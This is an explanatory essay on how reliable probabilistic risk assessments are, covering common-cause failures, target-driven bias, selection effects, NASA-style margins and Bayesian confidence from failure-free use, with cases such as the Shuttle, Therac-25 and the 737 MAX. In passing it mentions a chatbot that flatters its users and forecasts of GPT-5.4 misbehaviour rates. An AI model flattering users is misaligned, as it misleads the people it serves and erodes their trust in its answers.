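Suppose a machine has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million.

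Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a faulty batch of sensors. Analysts call this share the beta factor. Shared causes disable both channels on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 1 in 20,000. Separate failures that coincide add (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 1 in 1.1 million. The machine therefore fails to stop on about 1 demand in 19,600, 51 times the first estimate.

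| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail | Times the estimate for independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 51 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 101 |

Adding a third channel hardly helps if the shared causes disable all three. The machine still fails to stop on about 1 demand in 20,000, whereas three independent channels would fail together once in a billion demands.

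Rae and colleagues once saw an estimate that a mechanical containment system had a 1 in 10⁷² chance of failing. The analyst had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which gives exactly that number if each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But a single technician with a badly set wrench could leave all twelve loose.

Some shared causes of failure never appear on an engineering diagram. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, points out that gas detectors, shutdown valves and water sprays may all depend on the same maintenance policy and budget, and even the same incompetent technician.

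Crawford dismisses beta factors as "fudge factors". Vesely and colleagues reply that analysts estimate them from the NRC's records of equipment that failed together. Such records are useful for pumps and valves in reactors, but a new kind of equipment has none. The analyst then has to guess the share, and as the table shows, the result is almost proportional to that guess.

### People, conditions and later changes

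Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation. Reviewers may barely notice assumptions of this kind. In the third European exercise, the original analysts assumed that workers would stop a leak within 20 minutes. The reviewers paid little attention to this assumption, but Fabbri and colleagues later found that the result was much more sensitive to it than to other inputs. At a steady rate, an hour-long leak releases three times as much gas as a 20-minute one.

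People may also offset a safety improvement by taking more risk, as some drivers with anti-lock brakes may have done. In Crawford's example from air traffic control, the British authorities decided to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft waiting to land when aircraft became better at holding their positions. An analyst who had assumed the old distance would remain would have overestimated the safety benefit.

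Another mistake is to apply a failure rate from one setting to another, as Boeing did when it based its 787 battery estimate on industrial cells. Crawford describes a weapon whose designers chose an electromechanical device with an excellent record elsewhere. They adjusted for the stresses of its new use and predicted 9.116 failures per billion operating hours. In a test of four devices, two failed before the group had run for a combined hour, each in a different way that the designers had not considered. The observed rate was more than 200 million times the prediction. Crawford picked this case because it was so bad, but it shows that a precise estimate can be very inaccurate.

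Risk estimates for oil and gas plants can miss because they predict major accidents largely from data on small leaks. Large leaks are so rare that analysts fit a curve to all recorded leaks and read the frequency of large ones from it. Miller explains that most recorded leaks are small ones from worn seals and loose joints, while major accidents tend to start with other causes, such as brittle metal or excessive pressure.

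Even a sound assessment can go out of date, because it describes the system as it was when assessed. Rae and colleagues found a report in which one section rated a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard that engineers had abandoned, as another section recorded. Knowledge about the surroundings can also change. The Fukushima plant's design allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Later modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and the wave that caused the accident was about 14 metres high. Vesely and colleagues say that the NRC reviews American reactors to check that their assessments' assumptions still hold. Without such reviews, an estimate may stay in use long after its assumptions have stopped being true.

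### Pressure to meet a target

An analyst who knows the safety target can meet it without inventing evidence. Suppose an estimate is the product of three inputs, and the evidence for each would also support a value half as large. Choosing all three lower values cuts the estimate to one-eighth, although each choice looks defensible on its own. An analyst may also keep checking an estimate that misses the target but stop once it passes.

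There is some evidence that estimates are biased toward their targets. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study*, complained of "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". Rae and colleagues found signs of contrived results, such as figures that exactly meet a target, in that review and in the post-Challenger review of the Shuttle's risk assessment. They recommend questioning any estimate close to its target. Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery equaled the limit for smoke, so it would have warranted such questions. A close match doesn't prove bias, though, because engineers often design a system to meet its target and no more.

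### Is it enough to rank the dangers?

Apostolakis published a defence of risk assessment in 2004, but Rae and colleagues note that he deliberately did not defend the overall risk estimate. He argued that quantifying risk helps analysts decide which scenarios matter most and see where they know too little. It also gives specialists from different fields a way to combine what they know. If he is right, an assessment can make a system safer even when its overall estimate is wrong.

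The ASSURANCE results give him some support. In the second round, the six teams that calculated frequencies differed by a factor of 615 on how often an accident involving the ship's unloading arm would happen, but all six ranked it as the most likely accident. They agreed less about how the other accidents ranked. One team moved the rupture of a truck's tank from least likely to fourth most likely between rounds. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead of calculating probabilities, had ranked that accident among the most likely from the start.

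Miller doubts that rankings are any more reliable than totals. Suppose one option has a risk of 5 and another a risk of 4, and each figure could be wrong by 1 in either direction. The first option could be riskier by as much as 3 or safer by as much as 1. This is a good objection if the errors are independent. But if both figures are ten times too high for the same reason, the order stays the same. Miller counts that as a failure too, because the difference between the options is also ten times too large. The size of the difference matters for deciding how much to spend on safety, but not which danger to tackle first.

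A ranking of dangers can't include one that nobody listed, and it can lead to bad decisions if its categories are poor. Miller reports that companies have built plants with welded joints instead of bolted flanges because flanges raise the calculated risk of leaks. Yet flanges make it easier to isolate and maintain equipment, including safety equipment.

Rae and colleagues consider Apostolakis's argument plausible but untested. Practitioners believe that putting numbers on risks helps them, but nobody has run a controlled comparison with cheaper methods that don't use numbers. His defence also doesn't justify one of the main uses of risk assessment, deciding whether a system's risk is below a safety target, because that requires the total risk estimate to be roughly right.

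### Why are airliners so safe?

Airliners seem to be an exception. Their makers have to show that catastrophic failures will be extremely rare, and crashes caused by technical failures are in fact very rare. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish such low failure rates. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that calculation can't either, because it depends on judgements about how well tests and models represent real flight.

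In his view, airliners became safe mainly through long service. Manufacturers build many aircraft of similar design, which together fly millions of hours, and investigators study the accidents in detail. Each new model changes relatively little, so most of what engineers learned from the previous one still applies. The calculations look accurate largely because experience had already shown that designs of this kind were safe.

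If Downer is right, an estimate for a truly novel system deserves much less trust than one for a new airliner, even if the analysts are equally skilled. Problems should also be most common where a design departs from its predecessors. Rockets fit this pattern. New launch systems failed far more often than established ones, and Delta, which engineers developed from an existing rocket, had a better start than most. The 787's lithium-ion batteries and the 737 MAX's MCAS, which both caused serious problems, were also new features on fairly conventional aircraft. But nobody has counted the new features that caused no trouble. Keeping changes small isn't a complete solution, because someone has to judge whether a change is small, and Boeing misjudged MCAS.

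Calculation has sometimes worked for new technology, which is the best reply to Downer. Rasmussen's team estimated the rate of core melts from little operating experience, and its estimate was probably only a few times too low. Downer's argument also matters less when failures are common enough to measure. Waymo's cars were new, but about 6 million test miles were enough to estimate their rate of airbag crashes to within a factor of five.

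Downer could answer that it took some 15,000 reactor-years to find out how accurate Rasmussen's estimate was, and a regulator in 1975 had to decide without that record.

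## In which direction do the errors run, and how can they be corrected?

Estimates have been wrong in both directions, but the largest errors were optimistic. In the table, an optimistic estimate is one that made a system look safer than it proved to be, or overestimated how many lives a safety device would save.

| Case | Estimate | Record | Error factor | Direction | Made before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
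| Ground electronics | 26 failure rates | 4 within a factor of two | 3.5 (median) | Mostly pessimistic | Yes |
| Military radios | 811 to 3,080 hours between failures | 51 to 6,903 hours | Up to 39 | Mostly optimistic | Yes, but the record is a test |
| Apollo Moon landings | Under 5% chance of success | 6 of 7 succeeded | About 7 | Pessimistic | Yes |
| Reactor core melts | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 3 in 15,080 | 4 | Optimistic | No, reactors were already running |
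| Shuttle, NASA management | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | 1,500 | Optimistic | No, but before the first loss |
| Shuttle, Weatherwax | 1 loss in 35 flights | 2 in 135 | 1.9 | Pessimistic | No, but before the first loss |
| Therac-25, wrong mode | 4 in a billion, no unit | At least 6 overdoses | Over 300 | Optimistic | Yes |
| 787 battery venting | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 3 in about 250,000 | 120 | Optimistic | Yes |
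| 737 MAX, Boeing | MCAS fault "major", not catastrophic | 2 of 3 known faults ended in a crash | No number | Optimistic | Yes |
| 737 MAX, FAA | 15.4 crashes over the fleet's life | 1 within about four months | 5 to 110 | Optimistic | No, after the first crash |
| Airbags | 4,410 to 8,960 lives saved a year | 2,790 in 2017 | 1.6 to 3.2 | Optimistic | Yes, apart from early trial cars |
| Seat belt laws | 5,920 to 7,510 more lives saved a year | About 7,800 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Slightly pessimistic | No, belts were long in use |
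| Waymo airbag crashes | 1.3 per million miles, implied by tests | 0.29 | 4.5 | Pessimistic | Almost entirely |
| GPT-5.4 misbehaviour | 20 rates | 15 within a factor of two | 1.5 (median), 21 (worst) | Mixed, largest errors optimistic | No, but before the team saw outcomes |

The largest pessimistic error is a factor of about seven, while the largest optimistic one is a factor of 1,500, partly because large pessimistic errors about rare events are hard to detect. Boeing's estimate implied 0.025 battery ventings in the 787's first 250,000 flight hours. If the true rate had been ten times lower, the expected number would have been 0.0025. At either rate, there would almost certainly have been no ventings in that period. Showing that the estimate was too high would have taken about 30 million flight hours without a venting.

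### How accidents select the cases

The Therac-25, the 787 battery and the 737 MAX are in the table because something went wrong and led to an inquiry. Risk estimates for cases selected this way would look optimistic even if every maker's estimate were correct.

Suppose 1,000 makers each introduce a new system, and each correctly expects 0.01 accidents in the first five years. About ten of the systems will have an accident. If investigators examine only those ten, each estimate will appear too low by a factor of 100, because the maker expected 0.01 accidents and one occurred. Across all 1,000 systems, the total will be about ten accidents, as the makers predicted.

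If ten of the 1,000 estimates are 100 times too low, about six of those ten systems will have an accident, and so will about ten of the other 990. Bad estimates then make up about 40% of the investigated cases, though they are only 1% of all estimates. Repeated accidents are much stronger evidence of a bad estimate, because about 98% of systems with two or more accidents have one.

Selection can't account for the worst errors in the table, because most of them involve repeated events. It explains why anyone looked at the 787 battery estimate, but not why the battery vented three times. But because the cases were selected, we can't tell from the table how common such failures are.

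Selective publication can also make forecasts look too pessimistic. Driverless car companies with worse records than Waymo's have published less, so there may be optimistic forecasts that nobody can check.

Selection bias least affects the cases in which researchers chose the sample without regard to the outcome. The Air Force team picked electronics that had well-kept records. Williams and colleagues reported all 20 of their GPT-5.4 forecasts, including one that was 21 times too low. The reactor count covers the world's whole commercial fleet. In these cases the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and the direction varied. This is probably the best guide to the error in an ordinary estimate, although only the reactor case involves a very rare failure.

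### A margin for what the analysts missed

NASA projects hold reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that safety policies have not required one for calculated risk. They propose a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks, expressed as a multiple of the calculated risk. A margin ratio of 4 means that the total risk is five times the calculated risk.

| Margin ratio | Multiply the estimate by | Conditions | Based on |
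|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Mature rockets and the late Shuttle |
| About 1 | 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least level with safety | Atlas |
| About 2 | 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and inclusive management | The Shuttle, had the post-Columbia improvements been there from the start |
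| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least level with safety, hierarchical management | The early Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya/Soyuz |

Suppose a space agency will accept one loss in 200 flights, and the analysis of a new spacecraft gives one in 500. With a margin ratio of 1, the total risk is one in 250 and the design passes. With a ratio of 4, the total is one in 100 and the design fails. To pass, its engineers would have to cut the calculated risk to one in 1,000. The decision therefore depends on how the agency rates its own deadlines and management, and few agencies will readily admit that they put safety second.

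The ratios come mainly from the Shuttle and rocket histories and share all the weaknesses of those reconstructions. Benjamin and colleagues also cite reliability data in which early risk was up to 12 times mature risk for some hydro-mechanical equipment and up to six times for US Army systems. They halve these figures to six and three to allow for improving technology, but they took that adjustment from the Shuttle.

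Apollo, the Shuttle, and the Hubble and Webb telescopes cost, or were on course to cost, between 3 and 4.6 times their first estimates. The optimism and deadlines that distorted those budgets may well distort safety estimates too, but the similar size of the errors in cost and risk estimates could be a coincidence.

The margin is valid only for a full risk assessment whose results are in line with those for similar, well-tested systems. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 would not qualify, because it left out software errors. Multiplying by five would have raised the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate to one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years, close to the observed one in 5,000. But even multiplying by ten would have left the 787 estimate 12 times too low and NASA management's Shuttle estimate about 150 times too low. The margin can also make a pessimistic estimate worse. Multiplying by five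 would have made the airbag crash rate implied by Waymo's tests about 22 times too high.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A margin of five does little for an estimate of one in a billion, because a single mistake could easily matter more than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an analysis gives the probability of an accident only on the condition that the analysis is sound. If X is the accident and A is the analysis being sound, the full probability is

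P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis gives a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it missed a hazard with a rate of 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

This expected rate is 11 times the stated figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possible mistake. If more engineering cut the calculated rate to 10⁻¹², the expected rate would still be about 10⁻⁸. Halving the chance of a missed hazard would do more, bringing the expected rate down to 6 × 10⁻⁹. For a system with a calculated rate of one in 10,000 per hour, the same chance of a mistake would make almost no difference.

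Error rates in other fields suggest that the chance of a serious mistake in a risk assessment may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Neither figure measures mistakes in risk assessments themselves.

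It is harder to estimate how dangerous the system would be if the analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would create matter able to consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw in the argument.

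After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimated risk to below one in a trillion.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the analysis raises it, because almost any alternative is higher and pulls the average up. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, such doubt could move an estimate either way. They also apply the argument to their own paper. In their main example, allowing for a possible mistake raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that this reasoning is right should still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

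An independent second analysis can reduce the doubt considerably. If each analysis has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing the hazard, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a million, and the expected rate falls back to about 10⁻⁹. If 5% of the mistakes are shared, perhaps because both teams trust the same data, the expected rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, still well below the 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ expected with one analysis.

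A fallback argument can help too. Strigini (2025) observes that safety analyses often contain unused evidence for weaker claims. In his example of new airliners, a 10% chance that the true accident risk is one in 100 per flight leaves an overall risk of about one in 1,000. If the analysts can also argue, with 90% confidence, that the risk is at most one in 10,000 even if their main claim is wrong, the overall risk falls to about one in 9,000.

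The result is very sensitive to these doubts. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the risk is one in a billion per use, and is otherwise sure only that it is no more than one in 1,000. The worst-case risk is then about one in 100,000. They want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Until someone does, both the level of doubt and the fallback limit are largely guesses, though the formula still shows where most of the risk lies. Applying both this correction and NASA's margin in full to the same estimate would allow twice for hazards that the analysts missed.

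### Learning from failure-free use

Once a system is running, its record can reduce the doubt. If a hazard caused failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of n hours without a failure would be e^(−n/100,000), so each failure-free hour makes it slightly less likely that the hazard exists. By Bayes' rule, the one-in-1,000 doubt from the earlier example shrinks as follows.

| Hours without a failure | Chance that the analysis missed the hazard | Expected failures per hour |
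|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 300,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 1 in 22 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

A single failure has a much larger effect. If one occurs in the first 100,000 hours, the chance that the analysis missed the hazard rises from one in 1,000 to 79%.

The table is too reassuring because it assumes that any missed hazard has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵. A hazard with a rate of 10⁻⁷ would be almost as plausible after 100,000 clean hours as before. Bishop and colleagues deal with this by assuming, at each point, the hidden failure rate that gives the highest risk given the record so far. Confidence then grows more slowly. Someone who starts 80% sure that the risk is at most one in 100,000 per use needs about 1,000 accident-free uses to believe that it is below one in 10,000.

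This kind of reasoning may explain how regulators can approve aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the aircraft's whole service life. If assessors are more than 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, a record of safe flights can justify confidence in roughly ten times as many future flights. A thousand test flights would cover the next 10,000, those 11,000 would cover another 110,000, and five such steps would take the total past 100 million. The weak point is the initial 90%, which Rushby and colleagues proposed to investigate but had not yet justified.

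The fleet must also grow slowly enough. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of a driverless vehicle for a restricted site, such as a mine. Its owners want 95% confidence that there will be no accidents, and are initially 92% sure that the vehicle has no dangerous fault. Each month a vehicle runs safely then justifies that confidence for five more months of operation. If five vehicles run safely for two years, their 120 vehicle-months justify it for another 600. Those 600 would last the same five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles joined them every month. If the owners had initially been only 50% sure, the 120 vehicle-months would have justified just 24 more.

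A failure-free record is much weaker evidence of safety after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven safely through winter and will now drive in summer. Even though the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count as only about 120 summer ones. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's school bus fault, which came with a software update, suggests that past driving can count for even less when the software changes.

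The record also has to be detailed enough to distinguish between types of failure. A car's safety monitor, for example, can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can end up far too optimistic.

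### Reliability growth

Bayesian updating changes what people believe about a system, whereas reliability growth makes the system itself safer.

For Molniya/Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues found that the early risk of a loss halved in about 40 flights. They describe it with the curve

risk after n flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

By this formula, the risk falls to a quarter after about 80 flights and a tenth after about 125, which fits their advice to drop the margin at that point. They attribute the similar pace to a shared policy of removing the cause of each failure as soon as it appeared. Some fixes also reduced other dangers. After Columbia, for example, inspections in orbit could reveal damage from meteoroids as well as foam. The formula gives a smooth curve, but the Shuttle's actual risk fell in steps and sometimes rose.

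This improvement took many failures. The curve for Atlas starts at a 43% chance of failure, which implies about 12 lost rockets in the first 40 flights. The figure of 40 also doesn't apply to systems that rarely fail. A fault that causes one failure in 10,000 uses has only a 0.4% chance of causing one in the first 40, so engineers are unlikely to find and fix it by then. They can learn from near misses instead, but only if people act on them. NASA's managers did not do so when the Shuttle's O-rings eroded.

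### When is it acceptable to wait for a failure?

Fixing faults after deployment makes sense when each failure does little harm, someone notices it quickly and the operator can stop the system. Suppose a new service has a hidden fault that causes one failure in 100,000 uses, and its operator needs two days to notice a failure and shut the service down. With a million uses a day, about 20 failures will occur in those two days. With a thousand uses a day, the first failure will appear after about 100 days, and the chance of another before the shutdown is only 2%.

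A small launch limits the damage after the first failure, but it can't prevent the first one. That may be acceptable for an uncrewed rocket or a chatbot that flatters its users, but it is much harder to defend for an airliner. A small launch also fails to limit the damage if people don't learn from the first accident. AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, misdiagnosed the machine's overdoses and told one hospital that there had been no others. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA projected 15.4 crashes if nobody fixed the plane, as The Columbian reported, yet let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

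In the most extreme cases, the first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where the feared accident would have killed all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if there were only one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit.

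Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and the machine had no record of safe operation that could justify it before it was switched on. For such systems, the evidence has to come from independent analyses and from critics assigned to find flaws. If the same model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, researchers can at least check those predictions first.
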